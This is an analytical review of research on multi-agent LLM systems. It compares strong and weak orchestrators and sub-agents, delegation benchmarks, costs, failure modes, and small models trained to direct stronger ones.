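The small team matched the large single agent in a sixth of the time. But it answered only two more questions than the single 8B agent, so most of the improvement over the bare model came from tools. The speed came partly from the team's harness, which gave the orchestrator a short record of each step, while the single agents reread their whole history every time. Żywot and colleagues did not test a single agent with the same short records, so their results don't show how much time delegation itself saved.

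On competition mathematics, the team scored 55% and the single 32B agent 45%. The short records seem to explain the team's higher score, which fell to 36.7% without them. The gain can't have come from delegation, because the reasoning orchestrator stopped calling its sub-agents on these problems.

Across five tests, turning on reasoning for the orchestrator added only 0.6 seconds per question, because the orchestrator then made fewer calls. Turning it on for the sub-agents instead added 6.1 seconds. A developer who wants a fast team therefore has more reason to turn off reasoning for the sub-agents than for the orchestrator.

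### A weak orchestrator over strong sub-agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found the opposite ranking. They gave teams 100 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which requires agents to combine facts from several documents. Each team had one orchestrator and three sub-agents, and the researchers tried a stronger and a weaker model from each of three companies in both roles:

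| Stronger and weaker model | Strong in both roles | Strong orchestrator, weak sub-agents | Weak orchestrator, strong sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 34% | 19% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 18% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43% | 37% | 42% |

In all three families, the team did better with the stronger model in the sub-agents than with it as the orchestrator. The differences are two, five and five questions out of a hundred, and each could easily be due to chance. Even if the two arrangements were equally good, all three comparisons would favour the same one about one time in four. These results are too weak to show that sub-agents matter more, but they count against a general rule that the orchestrator matters most.

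Kim and colleagues also write that the Claude team with the weaker orchestrator beat the all-Sonnet 4.5 team by 31%. That calculation uses a score of 32% for the all-Sonnet 4.5 team, but their detailed results imply 43%, which would put the mixed team one percentage point behind. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, this is poor evidence that a weaker orchestrator can improve a team.

The losses compared with all-strong teams are clearer. With a weak orchestrator, the GPT team did 13 percentage points worse and the Gemini team 14 points worse. On Zettl and Gosmar's harder programming tasks, the loss was similar, at about 10 points, when Haiku 5.5 planned and reviewed for Opus 5.5.

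The three pairs also differ in what "weaker" means. GPT-5 nano is a smaller model from the same generation as GPT-5, while Gemini 2.0 Flash is both older than Gemini 2.5 Pro and from a faster tier. Sonnet 3.7 is older than Sonnet 4.5 but from the same tier. Only the Claude pair tests an older orchestrator without also changing the tier, and the loss there was one point. The Claude and GPT pairs had similar gaps in general ability, 13 and 12 points on the index that Kim and colleagues used. An older full-sized model may therefore be a safer orchestrator than a new small one, but a single comparison on 100 questions is weak evidence for that.

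None of these experiments changed the model's training cutoff while keeping its ability the same. They also provide little evidence about recent knowledge, because the answers to BrowseComp-Plus questions are in a fixed collection of documents.

The conflict with the two earlier studies probably comes from how each harness divides the work. Żywot and colleagues' sub-agents received a short task and replied once, so the orchestrator had to do all the multi-step reasoning. In *OptAgent*, the orchestrator usually told the specialists which tools to use. Kim and colleagues' sub-agents could take three steps in each of up to five rounds, choosing their own searches and deciding what to read. A strong model is most useful in whichever role makes the hard decisions, and the developer has much control over which role that is.

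In the payroll example, the orchestrator needs a lot of knowledge about data protection to specify which regulator's website the searcher should open and which law it should look for. It needs less if it leaves a capable searcher to find the current rules, but it still has to detect when the rules that come back are for the wrong country.

### Strong orchestrators with cheap sub-agents

The arrangement that model makers recommend has stronger support. In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) built a harness around Claude Code in which a frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, directs sub-agents that run on a small model on the user's own computer. The small model was either Qwen3.8-27B, which needs a workstation, or MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop.

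On 694 search questions, Sol answered 663 correctly with its usual setup and 663 with the 27B model doing most of the searching. Sol's cost fell by 59%. On 50 long coding tasks, the saving was 67%, again with no loss:

| Sub-agents | Instruction on what to delegate | Tasks solved, of 50 | Sol's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | 29 | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 28 | 55% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | No | 22 | 51% |
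| GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 34 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 29 | 33% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | Yes | 30 | 34% |

When the small models worked alone on 30 of the coding tasks, the 27B model solved five and the 2B model solved none. As sub-agents, they found the relevant code, reproduced bugs and ran tests, while Sol wrote the code and decided which of their findings to rely on.

The instruction made a large difference, especially with the 2B model. Sol was to delegate investigation and testing, make the code changes itself, ask for short reports, and check any fact that a repair depended on. Without the instruction, the team with the 2B model solved seven fewer tasks than Sol did with its usual setup, but adding it eliminated the loss. A test of 50 tasks could still miss a small drop in quality. The search result is more reliable because it is based on many more questions.

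These savings are smaller than the 89% in the earlier calculation, partly because Sol still took about 47 turns per coding task, which is much more work than reading five short reports. The figures leave out the cost of running the small models. At a commercial provider's price for the 27B model, the total would be 38% of the original cost instead of 33%.

Delegation saved more on longer tasks. Sol's cost fell to about a quarter on tasks where it would have made more than 200 calls alone, but only to about 60% on tasks with fewer than 25. On 11% of those short tasks, delegation cost more. Delegation also increased the median time for long coding tasks from 25 minutes to 38 with the 27B model.

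Claude Opus 5.5 saved less than Sol as an orchestrator. With the small models, it solved an average of 38 of the 50 tasks, compared with 34 in its usual setup, but its cost fell only to 69% of that setup's. Opus already planned before acting and took few turns, so it had less work to delegate. It also wrote longer briefs, averaging about 130 words compared with Sol's 45.

Samway and colleagues found a similar limit on what cheap sub-agents can do. When Luna sub-agents investigated the program and Sol wrote the code, the team achieved 47.5% of an all-Sol team's improvement for 13.9% of the added cost. When Luna sub-agents wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol alone and cost more. Increasing the number of investigators to 16 brought the team within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. Adding more than four coders or testers brought no further benefit.

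Anthropic reports a comparable result for its own models. Fable 5 directing Sonnet 5 sub-agents reached 96% of the all-Fable score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, at 46% of the cost. The research system Anthropic described in June 2025 had the same structure, with Claude Opus 4 directing Sonnet 4 sub-agents.

All of these teams had a strong orchestrator, so they only show how weak sub-agents can be when the orchestrator gives them narrow jobs and checks the results. The evidence on how weak an orchestrator can be comes from the smaller experiments above, and from separate work on models trained to direct others or allowed to ask for advice.

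### Which tasks gain from an orchestrator

Before choosing an orchestrator, a company needs to know whether its work benefits from one. Kim and colleagues tested this across 260 combinations of model, task and team layout. They used nine models and six sets of tasks, and gave single agents and teams the same tools and roughly the same total budget. Averaged over the models, adding an orchestrator and three sub-agents changed the success rate as follows:

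| Type of task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with an orchestrated team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis splits well among sub-agents because one can read company filings while another looks at regulation and news and a third studies the effect on operations. In Minecraft planning, each step depends on the one before, so the work does not split well. Teams created separate jobs for looking up a recipe and checking the inventory, when only the crafting needed doing.

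Teams also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. When a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to make results worse. This was the study's best-supported finding statistically. It suggests that companies should repeat the comparison when they upgrade their models, since a task that once needed a team may no longer need one.

The equal budgets make teams look less useful than they can be. Each run had an average of only 4,800 tokens for reasoning, which the team's agents had to share. Samway and colleagues let their teams spend three to seven times as much as a single agent, and the teams did better. A company willing to pay more for a better answer may therefore benefit from a team even in cases where Kim and colleagues found no gain.

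Their study also reports that errors grow 17.2-fold when agents work independently, 7.8-fold when they debate with each other, and 4.4-fold when an orchestrator checks their work. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text in the agents' logs, and not counts of wrong answers.

The differences in final results were much smaller. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, independent agents on 63.0%, and orchestrated teams on 53.7%. In the independent teams, software joined the agents' answers without comparing them. Orchestrated teams avoided the extra failures this caused, but on average they were no more reliable than a single agent. The main experiments used the same model in every role, so they did not measure how much of this protection a team would lose with a weaker orchestrator.

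The office tasks are the closest to everyday business work. They involve email, calendars, customer records and project plans, with 16 tools to choose from. An orchestrated team did no better than one agent on them, and across all six sets of tasks, orchestrated teams took almost four times as many turns as a single agent. For such routine work, a company should try a single agent before paying for an orchestrator of any strength.

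## Tests of whether fast models delegate well

A capable model can still delegate badly, for example by starting sub-agents for work it could finish faster alone. Two studies from 2026 tested delegation on business-style tasks, and their results seem to conflict. In the test of Writer's software, Ali and colleagues found that a fast-tier model completed fewer than half of the tasks that called for sub-agents. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues) found that two fast-tier models delegated about as well as larger models, or better.

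### Writer's test and the capability floor

Ali and colleagues ran 22 tasks on six models under two harnesses. The tasks included answering questions about documents, drafting text, making slides and following multi-step workflows. Writer's older harness sent a long prompt again at every step and could not start sub-agents. Its new Agent Harness caches and compacts the history and allows delegation. A panel of language models judged the results against fixed criteria.

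| Model | Cost per task, old → new harness | Average quality, new harness | Change in quality | Delegation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra X6 | $0.25 → $0.12 | 0.87 | +0.08 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.24 → $0.15 | 0.86 | +0.07 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 | $0.19 → $0.13 | 0.82 | +0.05 | 0.70 |
| GLM 5.1 | $0.21 → $0.11 | 0.78 | +0.03 | 0.58 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | $0.18 → $0.07 | 0.75 | +0.01 | 0.45 |
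| Qwen 3.6 | $0.16 → $0.09 | 0.68 | −0.03 | 0.42 |

The new harness cut every model's cost by 33% to 61%, because the savings come from ordinary code that works the same way whichever model it runs. The better a model had scored under the old harness, the more its quality improved under the new one. Of 48 comparisons, each covering one model on one type of work, seven showed a clear drop in quality, and five of those were on Qwen 3.6. Gemini Flash 3.5, the only fast-tier model, had one clear drop, in using outside software tools. The average score on the most expensive task, a multi-step research report, fell from 0.80 to 0.60, which the paper attributes to the smaller models.

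Ali and colleagues conclude from the delegation scores that a model needs a minimum level of capability to delegate well. They recommend turning delegation off for models below that level and sending any request that will need sub-agents to a strong model, however simple the request looks. The break-even rule supports this. Flash cost 8 cents less per task than Sonnet 4.6 and scored 0.40 lower on delegation. If delegated tasks cost about as much as the average task, Flash is the better choice only when a failure costs less than 20 cents.

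The test cannot show exactly how capable a model must be to delegate well. Its 22 tasks cover nine types of work, so the delegation score probably comes from only a few tasks. The paper also doesn't report how a single agent did on those tasks, so Flash might have failed some of them when working alone too. The company Writer employs all the authors and sells Palmyra X6, which ranked first. The models are also out of date, since Anthropic has replaced Sonnet 4.6 twice.

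### Measuring delegation against an ideal plan

Ding and colleagues used 166 office-type tasks, such as reporting on course enrolment or turning a set of research papers into a spreadsheet and slides. They wrote an ideal plan for each task that specifies which sub-agents to start, when, and for what. The plans call for sub-agents in 89 tasks and for the orchestrator to work alone in the other 77. Eight models did every task twice, once as a single agent and once with the option to delegate. The study uses four main measures:

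- The under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 tasks needing sub-agents in which the model started none.
- The over-delegation rate is the share of the other 77 tasks in which it started at least one.
- The match score compares the jobs the model handed out with those in the ideal plan. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 41% of the jobs it handed out were in the plan, and they covered 56% of the planned jobs. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 47%.
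- The utility compares the model's results with sub-agents to its own results alone. There is one utility each for success, steps and cost, and 50% means no difference.

For steps and cost, where lower is better, the utility is:

alone ÷ (alone + with sub-agents)

GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, took 25 steps to produce a course enrolment report by itself and 63 with sub-agents. Its utility for steps on that task was 25 ÷ (25 + 63), or 28%. It ran four sub-agents one after another, although they could have worked at the same time. When sub-agents run in parallel, only the slowest one's steps count. GLM-5.3 ran its sub-agents in parallel and cut the same task from 36 steps to 23, a utility of 61%. The published utilities use averages over many tasks.

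The overall index is the match score multiplied by the average of the three utilities, so a model that followed every plan perfectly but gained nothing from following them would score 50%.

### How the fast models compare

*MS-Eval* reports how many more or fewer tasks each model finished with sub-agents, but not the totals. For five of the eight models, the totals follow from its counts of individual cases:

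| Model | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | Match score | Overall index | Tasks finished, alone → with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 51.1% | 24.6% | 7 more |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 47.6% | 22.7% | 111 → 128 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 20.8% | 146 → 146 |
| Kimi-K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 34.1% | 17.9% | 17 more |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 37.0% | 16.9% | 2 more |
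| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 41.0% | 15.6% | 120 → 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 31.4% | 13.2% | 129 → 122 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 15.5% | 6.3% | 99 → 105 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash came third on the index and GLM-5.3-Flash fifth, both ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. GLM-5.3-Flash also had the highest utility for steps of any model, at 54%. GPT-5.6 Sol started sub-agents in 72 of the 77 tasks that didn't need them, and finished 36 fewer tasks than when it worked alone.

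A model with a higher index does not necessarily finish more tasks. Qwen-3.8-Max scored much higher on the index than Claude Sonnet 5 but finished 128 tasks with sub-agents, while Sonnet 5 finished 129 without any. A model scores higher on the index when it follows the authors' plans and when it improves on its own earlier result, even if that result was poor.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash finished 88% of the tasks, more than either of the closed models. But it finished the same number when it worked alone, and on the tasks where it delegated and succeeded, delegation about doubled its cost. This is good evidence that a fast-tier model can handle this kind of office work, but much weaker evidence that it makes a good orchestrator.

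The comparison may also favour DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Ding and colleagues chose their sub-agent design by testing it on that model. They ran each model at its maker's default effort, which was high for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and medium for GPT-5.6 Sol. They did not test a top-tier Claude model or any GPT-6 model.

Unnecessary delegation matters less when the model is cheap. Allowing sub-agents added about 10 cents per task for GLM-5.3-Flash and $4.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

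### Why the two studies disagree

The Writer score is the share of delegated tasks that a model completed, while the *MS-Eval* index compares each model with itself and with a plan. The fast-tier models also differ. DeepSeek-V4-Flash could finish most of its tasks alone, while Gemini Flash 3.5 was one of the weaker models in Writer's test even before delegation.

In both studies, the sub-agents also appear to run on the same model as the orchestrator. A low score could therefore come from poor delegation or from poor work by the sub-agents. Xiong, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *ClawArena-Team*, separated the two by giving every orchestrator the same small Gemma 4 sub-agents. The orchestrator could read only text and could open only some of the folders, so it had to delegate the rest. The benchmark has 258 questions across 41 simulated projects in fields such as law, medicine and business:

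| Orchestrator | Questions answered correctly | Orchestrator's cost for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4% | $92.80 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8% | $23.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.5% | $20.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.6% | $39.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 60.9% | $15.00 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 34.5% | $0.80 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash came second of twelve models, ahead of Sonnet 4.6, which had scored almost twice as high as Flash on delegation in Writer's test. Qwen3.6-27B tied with Sonnet 4.6. Each model had only one run, so small gaps mean little, but the results are evidence against using Writer's scores as a general ranking of orchestrators. However, Flash cost more here than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

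GLM-4.7-Flash's results provide independent evidence of a capability floor. It scored 22 percentage points below the next-weakest model, started the fewest sub-agents and often chose the wrong kind of sub-agent for the file. The newer GLM-5.3-Flash showed no similar drop in performance in *MS-Eval*. The benchmarks differ, but a company cannot tell from the word "Flash" whether a model is above the floor.

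Every orchestrator gave its sub-agents too much file access. On average, sub-agents opened fewer than half of the files they were allowed to open. Fable 5 did little better than Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 49% against 46%. A business with confidential files therefore needs the harness to limit access, even with a strong orchestrator.

How often a model delegates also depends on its instructions and harness. Ding and colleagues gave every orchestrator examples of when to delegate, which may have encouraged GPT-5.6 Sol to delegate too often. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used prompts that neither required nor forbade sub-agents. Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs and GLM-5.3-Flash in 74, while agents in OpenAI's Codex never did. Frequent delegation isn't a sign of skill. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting work, Fable 5 started sub-agents in 89%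 of runs but scored within a point of its result under another harness. The paper attributes heavy delegation to the model's preference, since it brought no matching gain in performance.

### Combining the sub-agents' reports

Another benchmark with a shared group of sub-agents is less favourable to fast orchestrators. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) barred the orchestrator from using tools or answering by itself, so it could only split the task, choose sub-agents and combine their reports. Over 400 tasks of eight kinds, GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 points, compared with 43.5 for Sonnet 4.6, 38.6 for Gemini 3 Flash and 33.1 for Haiku 4.5. Haiku did better as an orchestrator than alone, where it scored 23.8, but part of its gain may have come from the other models it could call.

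The weaker orchestrators had the most trouble combining their sub-agents' reports. A model may split a search well among five sub-agents and still produce a poor table from their findings. On tasks that required wide web searches, Haiku scored about half as high as GPT-5.4.

Gao and colleagues narrowed the gap by giving orchestrators notes on how to organise the work and what each sub-agent's model was good at. A language model wrote the notes from records of GPT-5.4's runs. With them, Haiku's score for writing long articles rose from 40.5 to 51.4, above GPT-5.4's score without notes, and its web search score rose from 19.1 to 23.6. Gemini 3 Flash improved on all four kinds of task they tried. When they removed parts of GPT-5.4's own notes one at a time, performance fell most without the descriptions of the sub-agents' models. A company could use a strong model to write such notes once and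 then run a fast orchestrator every day. But the notes came from runs on the same benchmark, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar work.

### When sub-agents helped and when they did harm

Ding and colleagues compared each model's two runs on every task, for a total of 1,328 pairs, and classified 625 as helpful and 703 as harmful:

| Result with sub-agents allowed | Pairs | Classification |
|---|---|---|
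| Finished a task that it failed alone | 130 | Helpful |
| Finished both times, at lower cost or in fewer steps | 495 | Helpful |
| Finished both times, at higher cost and in no fewer steps | 349 | Harmful |
| Failed a task that it finished alone | 124 | Harmful |
| Failed both times | 230 | Harmful |

The rescued and lost tasks nearly cancel out, so the success rate across all eight models was 72.9% without sub-agents and 73.3% with them. The "helpful" label is also generous, because it would include a run that saved one step but cost three times as much.

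In 559 of the pairs, the orchestrator could have delegated but worked alone, so the difference must come from its changed instructions or from chance. This was true of 89 of Kimi-K3's 130 helpful cases. Of the remaining 769 pairs, 320 were helpful and 449 harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 130 of the harmful cases, but even without that model, harmful cases slightly outnumbered helpful ones.

Sub-agents helped mainly by keeping long material out of the orchestrator's context and by working in parallel. On one task, Kimi-K3 hit the limit of 100 steps when it worked alone. With several sub-agents reading course pages at once, it finished in 67. The study divides the harm that involves sub-agents into these main types:

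| Type of failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Error passed along | The orchestrator or another sub-agent uses a wrong or incomplete report without checking it |
| Unnecessary delegation | Handing over and checking the work takes more effort than doing it |
| Wrong assignment | The brief, tools or choice of sub-agent doesn't fit the task |
| Repeated context | Several sub-agents each read the same large amount of text |
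| Redundant work | Agents repeat checks, redo work or take detours |
| Failed parallel work | Splitting the task adds cost but saves no time |
| Missing final step | Sub-agents do the main work, but the orchestrator never assembles it |

Errors passed from one agent to the next caused 33 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 45 lost tasks. In one of these, it had to report on the workload of teaching assistants. A data sub-agent took only a few steps and returned a summary without important details. The sub-agents that wrote the spreadsheet and the email relied on that summary, and the task failed after 41 steps, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had finished it alone in 21.

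DeepSeek-V4-Flash's most common problem was unnecessary delegation. For a literature review, it correctly sent five sub-agents to look for papers in parallel, but then started another to write the document. That sub-agent took 70 steps, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had needed only 51 when it did the whole task alone. Such mistakes waste money but don't spoil the result, so companies can tolerate them more easily in a cheap model.

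The way a developer describes the sub-agents also changes how often the orchestrator uses them. Ding and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Arrangement | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | Match score | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sub-agents: a planner, an explorer and a coder | 52.8% | 9.0% | 27.1% | 42.9% |
| Specialised sub-agents for research, data, documents and other work | 16.8% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 43.8% |
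| General sub-agents, with a compulsory planning step | 15.7% | 61.0% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| General sub-agents, with the ideal plan supplied | 2.2% | 1.3% | 92.5% | 42.2% |

The paper recommends specialised sub-agents because they had the highest overall index without the ideal plan. Most of that advantage comes from the match score. With specialised sub-agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash delegated in 118 tasks instead of 49. This covered more of the planned jobs but also led to much more unnecessary delegation. Average utility hardly changed, so a company that already uses general sub-agents has little reason to expect better results from specialised ones.

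### Delegation compared with a single agent

When DeepSeek-V4-Flash directed copies of itself, it finished no more tasks than it did alone, even with the ideal plan. On the tasks where it delegated, it used about 13% fewer steps but cost more than three times as much. The plans are the authors' judgments of what would be efficient, so a better plan may exist.

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six published team designs with a single agent on 3,302 questions in mathematics, coding, reading and following instructions, using GPT-4.1 throughout. Only one design did better, scoring 79.7% against the single agent's 76.7%, and it used 27% more tokens. The other five scored between 1.7 and 8.8 points lower than the single agent, and one of them used more than four times as many tokens.

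Some teams started with correct answers but ended with wrong ones. Fu and colleagues tracked answers to 371 school-level maths problems, from the first agent's to the last, in a team whose agents discuss each question. The team changed 36 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only six wrong ones.

The results were better on GAIA, the test of searching and reading files that Żywot and colleagues also used. Jarvis, which is based on *HuggingGPT*, was the design most like an orchestrator with sub-agents. With GPT-4.1, it answered 77 of 165 questions, compared with 62 for the single agent. With the weaker Qwen3-32B, it answered 43, compared with 51. Three of the six designs beat the single agent with GPT-4.1, but none did with Qwen3-32B. Each figure comes from one run, but the pattern agrees with Writer's finding that stronger models gain more from added structure.

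The harness may matter more than the number of agents. Fu and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, inside Claude Code with sub-agents. It answered 110 of the GAIA questions and used about a ninth as many tokens as their single agent. Because the limits on each run differed, it is unclear how much of the gain came from delegation, but the study does show that an older model can score much higher in one harness than in another.

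An orchestrator has more to gain when its sub-agents run on models with different strengths. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let each of 11 models hand parts of a task to any of the others. They estimate that ideal delegation would raise success rates by 15 to 31 percentage points. This optimistic upper limit assumes that the orchestrator gives the whole task to the model with the best record on the main skill involved.

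The orchestrators fell far short of that limit. When they could look up each model's record, the share of hand-overs that went to the best-suited model rose from 14% to 30%, but overall results did not improve. One likely reason is that they seldom delegated. Without those records, they delegated about 0.4 times per task on GAIA and only 0.02 times on customer service conversations. They also favoured models from their own maker, choosing them 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as expected by chance.

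## Small models trained to direct stronger ones, and fast models that ask for advice

Instead of using a fast model without extra training, a company that doesn't want to pay for a strong orchestrator can train a small model to direct stronger ones, or let a fast model do the work and ask a stronger one for advice. The weaker model is in charge in both cases, but the stronger models account for much of the published scores, so those scores don't show that a weak model is enough on its own. A weak model also often fails to recognise when it needs a stronger one.

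### How ToolOrchestra trains a small orchestrator

NVIDIA's position paper on small models gives the example of a mixed system in which a large model directs a small one. Some of the same researchers then tried the reverse in *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to direct models as strong as GPT-5.

The orchestrator treats GPT-5 as a tool, alongside web search, a search of local files, a program that runs code, and several other language models, each with a short description. To describe a model, the researchers recorded how it handled ten training tasks and had another model summarise its strengths and weaknesses. The description of Qwen3-32B, for example, includes a warning that the model sometimes gets the inputs to tool calls wrong. The orchestrator calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, for up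 to 50 turns.

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software makes the steps of well-rewarded attempts more likely. Su and colleagues wanted to reward low cost, speed and respect for the user's preferences as well as correct answers. For each attempt, they therefore recorded whether the answer was correct, what it cost, how long it took, and how often the orchestrator called each tool. They then scaled each measure against the other attempts in the same group:

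scaled value = (value − lowest in the group) ÷ (highest in the group − lowest in the group)

Cost and time count as negative numbers, so the cheapest attempt gets 1 and the most expensive gets 0. Each measure has a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how much the user cares about it. The reward is the sum of each weight multiplied by its scaled value if the answer is correct, and zero if it is wrong.

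Suppose a user cares equally about correctness, low cost and searching the company's own files, and doesn't care about speed. The orchestrator attempts the same question three times:

| Attempt | File searches | Cost | Correct? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 cents | Yes | 0.5 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.3 | +1.27 |
| B | 0 | 30 cents | Yes | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.0 | −0.11 |
| C | 4 | 5 cents | No | 0 | −1.17 |

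The last column shows each attempt's group-relative advantage, which is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the steps of attempt A more likely and those of attempt C less likely. It also makes the steps of attempt B slightly less likely, even though B was correct, because another attempt got the right answer for a third of the cost.

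The weights can encourage the use of a tool but cannot prevent it, since the lowest possible weight is zero. In one of the sample preferences, an employee with confidential data wants to avoid outside models as far as possible. A company that strictly bans outside models would have to remove them from the list of tools.

The researchers trained the orchestrator on an existing set of reasoning questions and about 4,000 synthetic tasks in ten fields, including finance, travel and online retail. For each field, a language model generated a database, tools for working with it, and tasks with a known correct sequence of actions. An attempt counted as correct only if it changed the right records, left the database in the right state, and gave the user the required information. The researchers also varied the available tools and their prices from task to task, so that the orchestrator could not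 learn that one model was always the best value.

### What the small orchestrator achieved

Su and colleagues tested the result on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of PhD-level questions in many subjects, and on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from up to 15 Wikipedia articles. The third test, τ²-Bench, simulates customer service for a phone company, a retailer and an airline. "Basic tools" in the table means search, running code and the functions specific to each test:

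| Model in charge | What it can call | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic tools | 4.7% | 26.5% | 40.7% | 1.3 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic tools and other models | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | Basic tools and other models | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents |
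| GPT-5 | Basic tools and other models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Basic tools and other models | 34.6% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 52.5 cents |

The costs are averages over HLE and FRAMES. The trained orchestrator did slightly better than GPT-5 with basic tools on all three tests, at about 30% of the cost and in less than half the time. The lead on τ²-Bench is doubtful, because OpenAI reports 84.2% for GPT-5 and the researchers could not reproduce that score.

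These scores are out of date. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. In *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone solved 98.3% of the test tasks in the phone-company part of τ²-Bench. The narrow lead over GPT-5 therefore doesn't show how a small orchestrator would compare with today's best models. The differences between the rows of the table are more informative.

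Most of the improvement came from access to stronger models. The untrained Qwen3-8B rose from 4.7% to 30.6% on HLE when it could call them, and it called GPT-5 six times per task on average. It scored 4.5 points below GPT-5 and cost only 9% less, about the same small saving as in the worked example for a cheap orchestrator with strong sub-agents. Training added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds, mostly by teaching the model when it didn't need GPT-5. The trained orchestrator called GPT-5 only 1.6 times per task and used GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-32B and file searches for much of the rest.

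The small orchestrator's score also depended on which strong models it could call. When the researchers replaced them with a set not used in its training, which included Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5, its HLE score fell from 37.1% to 22.0%. Opus 4.1 scored 19.8% by itself with basic tools. With either set, the orchestrator scored about two points higher than a leading model in the set did alone.

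That test also suggests that a company may be able to keep an older orchestrator when it upgrades its sub-agents, provided that someone describes the new models accurately. The small model had never worked with the new models and had only their descriptions, but it still scored higher with them than the five untrained orchestrators and GPT-5 did. The company should check the cost again, though, because the price per question rose to 34.8 cents, almost four times the price with the original set.

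A capable model can still be a poor orchestrator. GPT-5 did much worse when it could call other models than when it worked alone, because it passed so much work to GPT-5 mini. In a pilot study, the researchers told two untrained orchestrators to get the best results at the lowest cost on 300 HLE questions. GPT-5 chose itself or GPT-5 mini 98% of the time, while Qwen3-8B chose GPT-5 73% of the time. GPT-5's choices show the same favouritism towards a maker's own models that Gao, Wang and colleagues found in *DecisionBench*. Qwen3-8B's reliance on GPT-5 is safer for quality but removes most of the saving.

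### Conductor, TRINITY and AOrchestra

Small orchestrators differ in how much they have to write. The Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Japanese company Sakana AI, was trained to write a complete plan of up to five steps before any work starts (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*). Each step names a model, gives it written instructions, and lists which earlier answers it may read. In one plan for a programming problem, the first model had to design an algorithm, and the second could read that answer and had to write the algorithm in Python.

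The Conductor could call GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models. It scored 87.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 84.8% for the best of those models. On a coding test, it scored 83.9% and GPT-5 scored 82.9%. Its plans averaged three steps. It was built on Qwen2.5, a 2024 model older than the best models it directed.

A version with 3 billion parameters learned to choose the same models as the 7-billion version but scored lower on the coding test. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the instructions it wrote. The weaker planner in *OrchBench* had a similar problem with hand-overs. Choosing a sub-agent seems to require less capability than writing instructions for one.

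*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), another Sakana AI system, directs other models without writing instructions for them. It adds a small decision layer to a model with 0.6 billion parameters and trains fewer than 20,000 parameters in total. At each turn, this layer uses the small model's internal representation of the conversation to pick one of seven models and one of three roles. A thinker plans, a worker produces a solution, and a verifier accepts it or asks for changes. The chosen model receives the whole conversation and a standard prompt for its role. Work stops when a verifier accepts the solution or after a fixed number of turns, normally five.

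TRINITY solved 86.2% of recent problems on the same coding test, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5. It probably learned, in part, to recognise the type of question. Xu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could perfectly tell apart the four kinds of training task using the internal representations that the decision layer reads. The system cannot use tools, so it could not have a model look up the current payroll rules.

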